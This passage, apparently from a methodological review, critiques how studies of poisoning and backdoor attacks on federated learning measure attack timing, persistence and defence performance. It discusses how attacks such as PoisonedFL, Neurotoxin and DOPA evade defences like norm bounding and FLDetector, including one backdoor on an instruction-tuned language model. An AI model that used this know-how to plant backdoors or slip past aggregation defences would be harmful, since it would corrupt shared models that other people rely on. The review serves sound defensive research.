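Sparse poisoning is less effective but much harder to notice, since accuracy in this system fluctuates by 2 or 3 points from round to round anyway. Kaur and colleagues also argue that it lasts longer, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They measure durability in two ways. Under FedAvg, the ASR took 120 rounds to settle below 25% after sparse poisoning and 82 after continuous poisoning, so the sparse backdoor lasted almost 50% longer. The total number of rounds with an ASR of at least 25% was 336 for sparse poisoning and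 301 for continuous poisoning, a difference of only 12%.

The two counts contradict each other if "settle" is taken literally, because an ASR that stays below 25% from round 120 onwards cannot be above it in 336 rounds. "Settle" probably means that the ASR stays below the threshold for a while and can rise again later. The 336 rounds would then be scattered, although the paper's abstract presents them as the time for which the backdoor stays above the threshold.

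The larger difference also depends on one version of the attack. When the attacker changed only 5% of the parameters, the ASR took 250 rounds to settle after sparse poisoning and 53 after continuous poisoning. Across the other four versions, the averages were 88 and 89 rounds, respectively. Under FedProx, the effects of continuous poisoning lasted slightly longer by both measures. The schedule therefore seems to have made no consistent difference to durability in this system.

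Kaur and colleagues don't say how many rounds each schedule poisoned. Training lasted 1,000 rounds, the attack began at round 50, and they mention 919 rounds after the attack, so it probably lasted about 30 rounds. Without knowing how many of those rounds were poisoned, readers can't tell whether sparse poisoning reduces accuracy less because the malicious updates are spaced out or because there are fewer of them.

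Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, does give approximate numbers. The attack keeps each malicious update within the normal range of sizes and builds up the backdoor gradually. In one version there was a malicious client in every round of a 300-round window. In two others, the attacker controlled 1% or 3% of 1,000 clients and waited for the server to sample them. One of the backdoors made a CIFAR-10 model label dogs as trucks:

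| Attacker | Poisoned rounds | Highest ASR | ASR 600 rounds after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client in every round | 300 | 93.6% | 54.7% |
| 3% of clients, random sampling | about 100 | 97.0% | 62.0% |
| 1% of clients, random sampling | about 30 | 92.8% | 33.3% |

With a tenth as many poisoned rounds, the backdoor reached almost the same peak but faded more. Neves attributes the weaker results under random sampling to fewer opportunities to attack. That explanation fits the attacker with 1% of clients but not the one with 3%. The 3% attacker poisoned a third as many rounds as the every-round attacker, yet its backdoors were stronger after 600 rounds in six of eight tasks. Perhaps it helps to have 30 malicious clients with different data, or to occasionally have two of them in the same round.

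Neves also tested a single malicious client among 1,000, which took part only about 15 times over a 1,000-round window. The ASR rose a little each time and fell back in between, but ended between 79% and 97%, depending on the backdoor. Stopping the test after the first of these updates would have made the attack look nearly harmless.

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) compared an attack that anticipates later honest updates with a simpler baseline. On CIFAR-10, the attack's average ASR after the last malicious update was 4 points higher than the baseline's when the attacker poisoned consecutive rounds, and 26 points higher when the attacker poisoned 100 random rounds out of 500. The text and a figure caption differ on whether there were 30 or 100 consecutive rounds, so the number of malicious updates may have changed along with their spacing.

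### A window too short for Neurotoxin

The length of the attack window can determine whether a slow attack appears to work. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared their own backdoor attack with Neurotoxin, which aims for durable backdoors. The server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and the attack window was 50 rounds. They averaged the ASR over the next ten rounds.

Neurotoxin's ASR under plain averaging was only 0.76% with one malicious client, which the server would sample about five times in 50 rounds. With ten malicious clients, its ASR reached 63.5% under plain averaging, but only 3.35% when the server limited the size of updates (norm bounding) and 1.67% when the server also added random noise. On these figures, norm bounding alone is enough to stop Neurotoxin.

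Qin and colleagues noticed that this didn't match the original Neurotoxin paper, in which the attacker took part in 40 consecutive rounds. So they kept the ten malicious clients and extended the attack window to 100 rounds. Neurotoxin's ASR rose substantially, and the results with norm bounding and with added noise now agreed with the original paper. They concluded that their implementation was correct and that the different attack window had caused the discrepancy.

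They deserve credit for running a longer test, but it is in an appendix, while the main comparison uses the 50-round window. That window favours a fast attack like their own, which reached an ASR of 100% under plain averaging with a single malicious client. The longer test also doubled the expected number of malicious updates, from 50 to 100. Finding out whether Neurotoxin needs more time or more updates would require spreading the same 50 updates over 100 rounds.

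Some of DOPA's advantage may not come from poisoning either. Qin and colleagues tried one of its optimised triggers on a model that had never received a malicious update, and the ASR was 50.38%. In some runs with Krum, the server rejected every malicious update in the window, and the ASR still reached 40% to 50%. Dao and colleagues similarly found that IBA's triggers had an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned anything.

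For attacks that optimise their triggers, the comparison therefore has to start at zero poisoned rounds. If a trigger already fools half the test images on a clean model, an ASR of 50% after one poisoned round is not evidence that the poisoning had an effect. The same check is useful when the trigger is a natural property of the input. A surveillance model will miss some crimes in dark footage even without an attack, so part of the ASR of 20% to 25% that remained in the video experiment may be ordinary error.

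### Updates that cancel out

Poisoning more rounds doesn't always do more damage. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) argues that in many untargeted attacks, the malicious updates from different rounds cancel each other out. The attacker chooses the most damaging update for each round separately, so it may push a parameter up in one round and down in the next.

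Suppose each malicious update moves a parameter by one unit, and the direction reverses with probability q from one round to the next. After T rounds, the typical distance from the starting point is about √(T(1 − q)/q) units. With q at 35%, 1,000 rounds move the parameter about 43 units. An attacker who never changes direction moves it 1,000. (This ignores honest clients, who would pull it back in both cases.)

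Xie and colleagues measured how often the direction reversed in two existing attacks on a model that recognizes handwritten digits. The server used the trimmed mean and had one fake client for every five genuine ones. In MPAF, the fake-client attack by Cao and Gong, more than 35% of the parameters changed direction in every round. In the Fang attack, the figure was around 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model made many errors. The figure then rose above 40%, and the model recovered. An experimenter who stopped after 1,000 rounds would have concluded that the attack succeeded.

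The paper's own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction for each parameter at the start and keeps to it, adjusting the size of its updates so that the server doesn't filter them all out. In the same digit task, the final error rate was 2.14% with no attack, 5.66% with Fang, 11.27% with MPAF and 88.73% with PoisonedFL.

These attacks differ in more than consistency, and inconsistent updates can still do serious damage. On CIFAR-10 with norm bounding, MPAF and PoisonedFL both raised the error rate to 90%, the level of random guessing. But when Xie and colleagues replaced PoisonedFL's chosen update sizes with enormous ones, the attack did about as well against norm bounding, the median and the trimmed mean. The fixed direction therefore seems to account for most of the attack's effect against those rules. In these experiments, 240 of the 1,440 clients were fake, so the result applies to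 systems that let in many fake clients.

One-shot tests cannot show whether malicious updates cancel or reinforce each other across rounds, because they include only one poisoned round. They also cannot test defences that rely on a client's history. FLDetector, for example, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates don't match. PoisonedFL evaded FLDetector completely because its malicious updates are so consistent from round to round.

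### Separating the schedule from the size

Four runs per defence would fill the gap in Dao and colleagues' image experiments: one poisoned round with an ordinary update, one with an enlarged update, and many poisoned rounds with each. If the trimmed mean stops enlarged updates but not ordinary ones, whether the attack lasts one round or many, the size of the update explains the reversal. If the trimmed mean fails whenever the attack lasts long enough, the number of poisoned rounds explains it. A fifth run, with the trigger but no poisoning, would give the baseline.

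All four runs should have the same number of attackers in each poisoned round. They should also have the same number of honest rounds between the last malicious update and the measurement, because otherwise a one-shot attack has far longer to fade than a continuous one.

Another useful comparison is between one update enlarged 20 times and 20 ordinary updates sent in separate rounds. Under plain averaging, both add about the same total to the model if the ordinary updates all point in the same direction. Any large difference in ASR then comes from spreading the contribution over time, which also lets the attacker adjust each update to the current model.

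An experimenter who can run only one schedule should choose one the attacker could follow. A single hijacked phone in a large system should poison one round or a handful, with the largest update the server will accept. A malicious hospital should poison every round, and the attack should last long enough for a slow method to finish.

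## When should poisoning start and stop, and how long should the model be watched afterwards?

A malicious update can do lasting damage or almost none, depending on when it arrives. Early in training, honest updates are large and soon overwrite whatever an attacker adds. Near the end, the model has almost converged, so honest updates are small and take longer to overwrite an attack. An attack in the last few rounds also leaves honest clients no time to repair the damage.

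Experiments often fail to separate these effects. If late poisoning looks more harmful, a converged model may retain the damage, or the experimenter may just have measured it right after the attack.

### Label flipping before and after round 75

Research on the timing of label flipping goes back to Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues' *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). They divided the training data evenly among 50 clients, and the server sampled five clients per round for 200 rounds. Five of the 50 clients were malicious (M = 10%). Each relabelled all its images of one class as another, for example changing every "dog" label to "cat".

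In one version of the experiment, the malicious clients took part only before round 75, by which time accuracy was improving more slowly. In the other, they took part only from round 75 on. The team measured recall, the fraction of test images from the relabelled class that the model classified correctly.

After early poisoning, recall recovered quickly and ended roughly where it would have been without an attack, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to recover. Under late poisoning, recall swung sharply from round to round, and on CIFAR-10 it ended about 10% lower than without an attack.

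The two attacks differed in length and recovery time, so this doesn't show that the later stage of training is more vulnerable. The early attack lasted 75 rounds and left 125 clean rounds for recovery, while the late one lasted 125 rounds and left none. The late damage also didn't persist, because recall returned to normal as soon as the server sampled fewer malicious clients, even right after a very bad round. When a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before, recall could drop by 40 to 60 points, and it could rise by as much when their number fell again.

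The final result therefore depended heavily on who took part in the last round:

| Relabelling | Final recall, at least one malicious client in the last round | Final recall, none |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane as bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Automobile as truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Dog as cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Trouser as dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Coat as shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt as T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

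The average difference is 12.08 points for the first three rows (CIFAR-10) and 24.46 points for the others (Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing).

With five malicious clients among 50 and five clients per round, the last round includes an attacker 42% of the time. Tolpegin and colleagues usually ran each experiment ten times, so about four runs would end on a round with an attacker, but anything from two to six is likely. On Fashion-MNIST, if six runs ended this way instead of three, the average final recall would be about 7 points lower, even with the same attack. Averaging over many late rounds would remove most of this noise.

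Tolpegin and colleagues also simulated attackers who make their devices available more often than honest clients do, so that each place in a round had a 60% to 90% chance of going to a malicious client. Recall fell by more than 20 points in some of these late attacks, and they concluded that attackers do most damage when they take part late and often. But such a round has 3 to 4.5 malicious clients on average, compared with 0.5 under random sampling, so the 10% of clients that were malicious supplied most of the updates.

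*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) later found slower recovery from the same attack. Clean training again undid poisoning from the first 120 rounds, but damage from later poisoning lasted for perhaps 30 to 50 rounds. Starting very late was also ineffective, because the attack needed several rounds to work.

A model may not always recover fully from early poisoning. *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2021) reports that if clients train on only part of their data in the initial phase, no amount of later training makes up the lost accuracy. That study had no attackers, but an attack that spoils much of the early training might have a similar effect, especially if malicious clients make up more than 10% of the total or hold data unlike everyone else's.

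### Why backdoor studies start from a converged model

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) inserted a backdoor into a word-prediction model at different rounds of training. Backdoors inserted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, but those inserted after round 1,000 (90% of the way through training) lasted a long time. The paper's explanation is that early in training the model learns patterns common to all clients, such as frequent words, while later updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data.

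Many experiments on backdoors now begin with a converged model. Dao and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds without attackers, until it reaches 74% accuracy. They then run the attack for 300 rounds, followed by 300 clean rounds. Starting from a converged model saves a lot of computation because every attack can start from the same saved model. It also suits a system like Gboard, where clients may keep updating a finished model for as long as people use it.

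The protocol assumes that the attacker does nothing for the first 2,000 rounds. With 10% of clients malicious and ten sampled per round, the attacker gives up about 2,000 malicious updates by waiting. The assumption is reasonable for malware that infects phones after an app's release, but a hospital with corrupted records would poison the model from the first round.

Starting late can also hide a defence's weaknesses. Dao and colleagues start each defence from a model already trained with FedAvg, then run a warm-up without attackers (300 rounds on CIFAR-10). When they trained models from scratch with each rule and no attackers, accuracy was 74.8% for FedAvg, 27.9% for the robust learning rate and 10.2% for FoolsGold. The robust learning rate had some of the lowest backdoor success rates in their tests, but an operator who used it from the beginning might never get a useful model.

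Honest clients' learning rate usually changes during training too, and the effect of that change can be mistaken for an effect of the attack. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) noticed that in the original evaluation of A3FL, honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. A lower rate makes honest updates smaller, so they counteract the backdoor less. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant at 0.02, the backdoor's success after the attack fell by about 42%, and the time it lasted fell by up to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell, by up to 9.7%. It is normal for the rate to fall during training, but experiments should start the attack at several points in the schedule, not only when the rate drops.

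### The clock starts at the last malicious update

Persistence is how long a backdoor keeps working after the last malicious update enters the model. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) defines it as the ASR t rounds after that update, with only honest updates in between, and reports clean accuracy at the same round. The paper calls success while poisoning continues "exposure". A backdoor that reaches 95% ASR under constant poisoning might disappear within ten rounds after the attacker leaves.

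One review covers 19 studies of backdoors that several malicious clients insert together. Twelve have no clean follow-up period, so they provide no evidence about whether the backdoor persists. In most of the other seven, the follow-up lasts 30 to 120 rounds.

Such studies can miss differences that emerge after the attack ends. The paper's own CIFAR-10 experiments compared two attacks by the same malicious clients, one in which each client used the whole trigger and one in which each used a single fragment. With the fragments close together, the two attacks had nearly the same ASR at the end of the attack window. After 100 clean rounds, the fragmented attack's ASR was 9.6 points lower on one model and 16.5 points lower on another.

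Counting from the end of the attack window can understate how long a backdoor lasts, because the last malicious update may come many rounds earlier. If one of 100 clients is malicious and the server samples ten per round, that client appears in a tenth of the rounds. In a long window, an average of nine clean rounds pass between its last update and the end of the window, and 12% of the time the gap is at least 20 rounds. With ten malicious clients, the average gap is only half a round, so the choice of starting point hardly matters.

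### What a lifespan of zero can mean

Many papers reduce persistence to a lifespan, the number of clean rounds for which the ASR stays above a threshold. Dao and colleagues use 50%. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| Attack and aggregation rule | Average ASR late in the attack | Highest ASR | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel trigger, FedAvg | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Fixed pixel trigger, median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 |
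| Rare inputs as triggers, FedAvg | 46.6% | 50.5% | 0 |
| IBA, FedAvg | 100.0% | 100.0% | 299 |

The third row has a lifespan of zero because the attack barely reached 50% in the first place, not because the model forgot the backdoor quickly. Dao and colleagues consider backdoors that use rare inputs generally more persistent than those that use a fixed pattern. On FEMNIST, where the ASR was much higher, the rare-input backdoor lasted 198 rounds, compared with 48 for the fixed pattern.

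A lifespan of 299 means that the backdoor was still working when the experiment ended. Two attacks with this score could differ by thousands of rounds, so papers should report it as "at least 299". The threshold also needs to be well above the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model, which was as high as 60% for IBA.

Lower thresholds give longer lifespans, and the difference can be large. In one run of the surveillance-video experiment, Kaur and colleagues counted 3 rounds above 50% and 382 above 25%.

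Papers also count the rounds in a lifespan differently. Suppose the ASR stays above the threshold for 20 clean rounds, falls below it for ten, rises above it for five, and then stays below. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) ends the lifespan at the first fall, which gives 20 rounds. Lachnit and Karame end it at the last round above the threshold, which gives 35. Counting only the rounds above the threshold gives 25. Publishing the whole ASR curve lets readers apply whichever definition they need.

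### How the server's learning rate affects forgetting

The first two rows of the table have almost the same average ASR but lifespans of 263 and 6 rounds. The server's learning rate, η, may explain much of that gap. Dao and colleagues found that a low rate slows the attack but makes the backdoor last longer, because recent updates, malicious or honest, then change the model less.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that with η = 1, each clean round undoes 5% of the change the attacker made. With a lower rate it undoes 5% × η, so the fraction left after t clean rounds is:

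(1 − 0.05η)ᵗ

Half the change is gone after about 14 rounds if the server learning rate η is 1, 27 if it is 0.5, and 138 if it is 0.1. The 300 clean rounds at η = 0.1 would undo only as much of the change as 29 rounds at η = 1. A real backdoor may not fade this smoothly, and the ASR isn't proportional to the change in the parameters, but it clearly makes little sense to compare lifespans from experiments with different server learning rates.

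The same applies to the attack window, since a low rate also slows the attacker down. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise between resisting the attack and recovering from it. When comparing attacks, it is more important to test them all at the same rate, preferably one the intended system would use.

How often the server samples each client during the clean rounds also depends on the number of clients. In 300 rounds, it would sample each of 100 CIFAR-10 clients about 30 times, but each of BackFed's 3,550 FEMNIST clients two or three times.

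### A fading signal is not a fading backdoor

If an experimenter watches the updates instead of the ASR, a successful attack can look as if it is dying out. Zhao and colleagues measured this in their instruction-tuning experiment, where honest clients unknowingly trained on poisoned data in all 100 rounds. They estimated the direction in which poisoned data pushed the model, then compared how much of the combined update lay in that direction with how much lay at right angles to it:

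signal = (length along the backdoor direction)² / (length at right angles)²

An update with a length of 0.6 along the backdoor direction and 0.8 at right angles has a signal of 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56.

The signal rose quickly, peaked, and then declined slowly. At first the model gets nearly all the triggered examples wrong, so these examples produce strong updates. Once the model has learned the backdoor, they produce almost no updates, and the affected clients' updates look like everyone else's. The decline therefore means the backdoor is in place. The peak came earlier when more clients held poisoned data.

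A defence that inspects updates has its best chance of detecting an attack around the time the signal peaks. If it starts only after that, it may find nothing suspicious, even though the model already has a working backdoor. Experiments on such defences should record both the signal and the attack success rate (ASR), and start the defence at more than one point.

### Does the evidence since 2020 contradict the early results?

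*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the timing of its backdoor attack hardly matters. One malicious client poisoned ten consecutive rounds, starting at either round 2,000 or round 2,090, and training continued to round 3,000. The backdoor worked and lasted in both cases. In a separate test with three malicious clients, the ASR stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack window.

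The two starting points are only 90 rounds apart, and both come after 2,000 rounds of training. The attack works at both, but this doesn't rule out that backdoors planted early in training fade quickly.

Recovery times differ greatly, however. The damage from the 2020 label-flipping attack could disappear within a few rounds, while this backdoor survived for hundreds. The attacker's goal probably explains most of the difference. Every clean round trains the model on correctly labelled dogs, which counteracts the flipped labels, but honest data rarely contradicts a backdoor.

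The trigger's design also matters. Zhu and colleagues search for a pattern that already pushes the current model towards the wrong class. Without this search, their ASR fell from 99.9% to 68.1%. The trigger, rather than the poisoning, may therefore account for part of the 900 rounds, as with DOPA and IBA.

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) tested a much wider range of starting points, from round 1 to round 450, on a CIFAR-10 model that converged in about 200 rounds. Starting between rounds 100 and 200 worked best. Poisoning continued in every round after it began, so a later start also meant fewer poisoned rounds. The result is useful for choosing when to begin such an attack, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model's maturity from the effect of the amount of poisoning. It also doesn't show how long the backdoor lasts after poisoning stops.

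Seddik and colleagues address the problem that an attacker often doesn't know when training will end. In their model, trainers update the model one at a time. Installing a backdoor takes a certain number of malicious steps, and removing it takes enough consecutive honest ones. Using a threshold of 50%, they estimated that a backdoor with a simple pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 takes two malicious steps to install and could survive 27 honest steps.

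If a fraction p of the steps are malicious and q = 1 − p are honest, the expected wait for 28 honest steps in a row is:

(1 − q²⁸) / (p × q²⁸)

With p at 10%, this is about 181 steps. The backdoor's persistence is still 27 steps, but the backdoor stays active far longer because attackers keep returning before it fades. By their formulas, it is above the threshold between 64% and 95% of the time over a long run. The lower figure assumes that an honest step wipes out a half-finished attack, and the higher one assumes that the step leaves the attack intact.

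These numbers don't carry over to FedAvg, where honest and malicious clients train in the same round and the server averages their updates. But the model does show why the 2020 advice to attack late is hard for a real attacker to follow. The attacker may not know which round is the last, and there may not be one if the system trains continuously.

### Choosing the window and the follow-up

None of these studies compared early and late poisoning, for both label flipping and backdoors, with equal numbers of malicious updates and equal recovery time. A fair version of the 2020 experiment would poison rounds 1 to 75 in one run and rounds 76 to 150 in another, then measure each model after 125 clean rounds, at rounds 200 and 275. Researchers should compare each model with an unpoisoned one trained for the same number of rounds, because accuracy might still be improving. A third run should start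 from a converged model and use the same schedule of malicious clients.

If malicious clients could be present from the beginning, at least one test should start in round 1 with the defence already running. If the attacker arrives after deployment, the test can start from a converged model.

Experimenters should ideally keep measuring the ASR after poisoning stops until it returns to its level on a model that was never poisoned. That may take too many rounds for the most durable attacks, so they can set a limit in advance and mark any backdoor that outlasts it. A limit of 100 rounds would be too short to rank the attacks Zhu and colleagues tested, since they report conventional backdoors typically fade over 100 to 200 rounds.

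## Which measures and background settings can reverse a result?

Two studies can test the same attack with the same malicious clients and still disagree because they report different measures or use different settings unrelated to the attacker, such as how evenly the data is spread across clients. Either difference can make a weak attack look strong or rank a poor defence above a good one.

### Three summaries of one run

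Suppose a run lasts 100 rounds and a backdoor's ASR peaks at 95% in round 60. In the last ten rounds, the ASR is 20, 75, 35, 10, 60, 25, 80, 90, 40 and 15%.

| Summary | Value | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ASR in the final round | 15% | The attack failed |
| Highest ASR in any round | 95% | The attack succeeded almost completely |
| Mean and standard deviation over the last tenth of rounds | 45% ± 28 points | The attack works in some rounds and not in others |

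Stopping two rounds earlier would have raised the final-round ASR from 15% to 90%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean and spread of both ASR and ordinary accuracy over the last tenth of rounds. Their printed formula needs correcting before reuse, because in a run of 100 rounds it adds up eleven values (rounds 90 to 100) but divides by ten. A backdoor that always worked would score 110%. They also call the spread a variance, but it is a standard deviation.

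Averaging the ASR over the last rounds makes sense only if it has levelled off. In one run by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the ASR was 11.8% at round 40 and still rising when training ended at round 50, so an average over the last rounds would have understated the level it was heading towards. The 11.8% was already far above the 0.6% (3 of 500 images) they measured without an attack.

The highest ASR has a different weakness, which is that it tends to grow with the number of measurements. A longer run, or one with more frequent tests, has more chances to catch a brief spike. Dao and colleagues report the highest ASR as an upper bound on what the attack achieved, alongside the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack window. The two can rank defences in nearly opposite orders. These are four of their eight rules on CIFAR-10, against a backdoor that uses rare inputs as triggers:

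| Rule | Average ASR late in the attack | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Robust learning rate | 2.8% | 100.0% |
| FoolsGold | 14.5% | 92.3% |
| Krum | 32.5% | 48.5% |
| FedAvg | 46.6% | 50.5% |

The robust learning rate ranks best of the eight aggregation rules by average attack success rate (ASR) late in the attack, but worst by highest ASR. On that second measure, Krum ranks best and plain averaging second. The paper also reports that the ASR under the robust learning rate exceeded 50% in 133 rounds after the attack, so the low average was misleading.

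The most important summary depends on how the operator uses the model. If phones receive a new version after every round, the mean shows how often the backdoor works. If the operator releases one model at the end, that model's ASR matters most. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), a blockchain-based defence, reports the final value, the best value and the mean of the last ten rounds. It points out that an operator with evaluation data would get the reported best accuracy by choosing the best version.

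That operator would choose by ordinary accuracy, though, because it doesn't know the trigger. For a backdoor, the matching figure is the ASR in the round with the highest ordinary accuracy, which may be far below the highest ASR. (None of these figures measures persistence, which requires clean rounds after the attack.)

### Accuracy lost compared with what?

Measuring the accuracy lost to an untargeted attack requires a second run without the attack. Everything else in that run should be the same, including the aggregation rule, the division of data and the schedule of sampled clients.

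Unless a defence's accuracy under attack is compared with its own accuracy without attackers, accuracy lost by using the defence can be mistaken for damage from the attack. Without attackers, Dao and colleagues got 74.8% accuracy from plain averaging and 54.1% from the median. Suppose the median's accuracy were 50% under attack. That would be about 25 points below plain averaging without attackers, but only about 4 points below the median without attackers. An operator needs both comparisons, because using the median loses the other 21 points even when there is no attack.

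The choice of rounds can also reverse a result. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the highest accuracy in each run, which doesn't reflect damage after the peak, while Mouri and colleagues compare the mean accuracy over the final 10% of rounds. Suppose a clean run peaks at 86% and settles at 85%. One attack holds accuracy at 80% throughout, and another lets it reach 84% before reducing it to 10% for the final rounds. The first attack lowers the highest accuracy by 6 points and the second by only 2, but they lower the final mean by 5 and 75 points.

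Overall accuracy can also hide which inputs an attack harms. Khan and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 under the trimmed mean, first with equal numbers of pictures in each class and then after removing 90% of the pictures from nine of the ten classes. With unequal classes, the average of the ten class accuracies fell from 52% to 27%. Overall accuracy fell less, from 68% to 48%, because the one large class made up about half of the test pictures and stayed fairly accurate under attack. With equal classes, overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 42.7%, so comparing only overall accuracy makes the system with unequal classes seem more robust.

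Combining accuracy and ASR into a single score creates further problems. Zhang and colleagues score a defence against backdoors as

robustness = (accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + 1 − ASR

with 2 as the best possible value. Consider a defence so strict that the model never learns and gives every picture the same label. On a ten-class task its accuracy is 10% with or without an attack. If that label isn't the attacker's target, the ASR is zero, and if both accuracies come from runs with that defence, the useless model scores a perfect 2. Reporting the three numbers separately avoids this.

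### Ideal and practical settings

Chen and colleagues tested backdoor attacks in an "ideal" and a "practical" setting. They used two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), two text datasets (IMDB film reviews and AG News articles) and two datasets of records (Purchase and Texas100, which contains hospital discharges). The server sampled ten of the 100 clients each round and used FedAvg. Chen and colleagues added no defence because few real systems seem to use robust aggregation rules; only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they list offer one.

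In the ideal setting, clients have similar data (except in FEMNIST, where each client keeps its original data), devices are equally fast, and every update reaches the server. In the practical setting, clients' data differ, slower devices do less training, and some updates never arrive.

Several attacks had an ASR near 100% on many datasets in the ideal setting, with little variation. In the practical setting, results depended much more on the dataset. On Texas100, the backdoor with rare inputs still worked well, while the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse. On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still had a high ASR. Results also varied more from round to round, particularly on the image and record datasets.

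The researchers varied a "poison ratio" from 1% to 10%. The term is ambiguous, but here it probably means the malicious share M, because the range matches the 1% to 10% of clients that they consider realistic. They do not specify the fraction of poisoned samples on each client.

In the practical setting, ASR often fell as this ratio rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that a larger budget doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. That may be true, but chance could also produce a dip between two ratios unless each point on the curve averages several runs. With M at 1%, there is one malicious client, and the server samples it about five times in the last 50 rounds of a 500-round run, though anything from two to eight times is common. The result also depends on what data that client holds.

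On Purchase, DBA had a high ASR at one ratio, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same ratio. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the attack would be hard to hide. The high ASR might not even indicate a backdoor, because a model that assigns every input to the attacker's target class also has an ASR of 100%, with an accuracy of about 1% on a task with 100 classes. An experimenter can check for this by measuring how often the model assigns inputs without the trigger to the target class.

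### What caused the gap?

The comparison shows that attacks can look stronger in a tidy simulation than in a messier one, but not why, because the data, devices and connections all changed together.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to attackers no longer taking part in every round. But they list only the three differences above between the two settings, and they describe random sampling of malicious clients as common to all the attacks. Participation can help explain the gap only if the ideal runs used a fixed schedule instead, which would be a fourth difference between the settings.

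The practical setting is also milder than its name suggests, because it splits the data among clients with α at 0.9, the most even of the three values BackFed lists from earlier papers. Larger differences between clients' data might widen or narrow the gap.

Model replacement may also have been at a disadvantage because its updates may not have been scaled up, which is part of the original attack. Chen and colleagues say that realistic attackers would not scale up their updates, and they don't give the scaling factors they used. If they removed the scaling, the poor results on Purchase are weak evidence about the original attack.

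The framework also includes untargeted attacks, but the paper leaves out those results as incomplete. Its broad conclusion that earlier studies overstate the risk of poisoning is therefore based only on backdoor attacks.

Separating the causes would take eight runs for each attack and dataset, one for every combination of similar or different data across devices, equal or unequal devices, and reliable or unreliable connections. These runs include the ideal setting with each factor changed alone, and the practical setting with each factor changed back alone. If switching to different data weakens an attack in the ideal setting, but switching back to similar data doesn't strengthen it in the practical setting, then data similarity interacts with at least one of the other factors.

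### Six pitfalls in 50 papers

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six common weaknesses in their experiments:

| Weakness | How common it is |
|---|---|
| A dataset on which most defences do well | About 30% of papers use only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% |
| Slow-converging training | About 40% |
| Only small systems | Only 24% test a cross-device system |
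| Weak attacks | About 40% |
| Only overall accuracy | Only 4% also report accuracy for individual clients |

They then retested three defences: the trimmed mean, the history-based detector FLDetector, and FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model after training by using stored updates to estimate what clients would have sent.

Except in the StackOverflow run, these experiments generally set M at 20%, which Khan and colleagues kept so that results could be compared with earlier work. The attacker could also usually see every honest client's update. The effect sizes below therefore apply to a very strong attacker.

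With FedAvg, the trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST and up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. (Another passage puts the MNIST loss at 2 points, from 98% to 96%.) FLDetector detected every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but none on FEMNIST. A paper that tested either defence only on MNIST would have badly misled readers.

FedRecover restored an MNIST model to 91% accuracy after an attack, one point below its original accuracy. It fell 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. Differences in training method probably don't explain the gap. The MNIST model used slow-converging training and the other two used FedAvg, but FedRecover also repaired MNIST models completely when they used FedAvg.

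Besides differing in difficulty, MNIST has ten classes and FEMNIST has 62, and each FEMNIST client holds one person's handwriting. To find out which difference matters, experimenters need to keep the images the same and change how they are divided among clients.

### How the data is divided

Khan and colleagues did this with Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean and the Fang attack, which pushes against the average honest update. They made clients' data differ in two common ways. The first sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra pictures of one class. The second draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, controlled by the parameter α.

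| Division of data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, small differences | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Groups, large differences | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 |

Both methods produce heterogeneous data, but the attack does three times as much damage in the last row as in the second. With the grouping method, clients in the same group have similar data, and all clients have about the same number of pictures. With the Dirichlet method, the number of pictures and the mix of classes both vary widely, so honest updates are further apart and a malicious one is harder to tell apart from them. A paper should therefore name its method as well as its parameter.

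Uneven data can also reverse the ranking of attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with similar and with different data (α = 0.5). In their benchmark, FLPoison, every client takes part in every round, and data-poisoning clients normally poison 20 of the 64 samples in each batch. These are some of the average accuracies across defences on MNIST:

| Untargeted attack | Similar data | Different data |
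|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Reversed updates | 51.5% | 42.3% |
| MinMax | 87.2% | 27.6% |
| MinSum | 87.9% | 26.0% |

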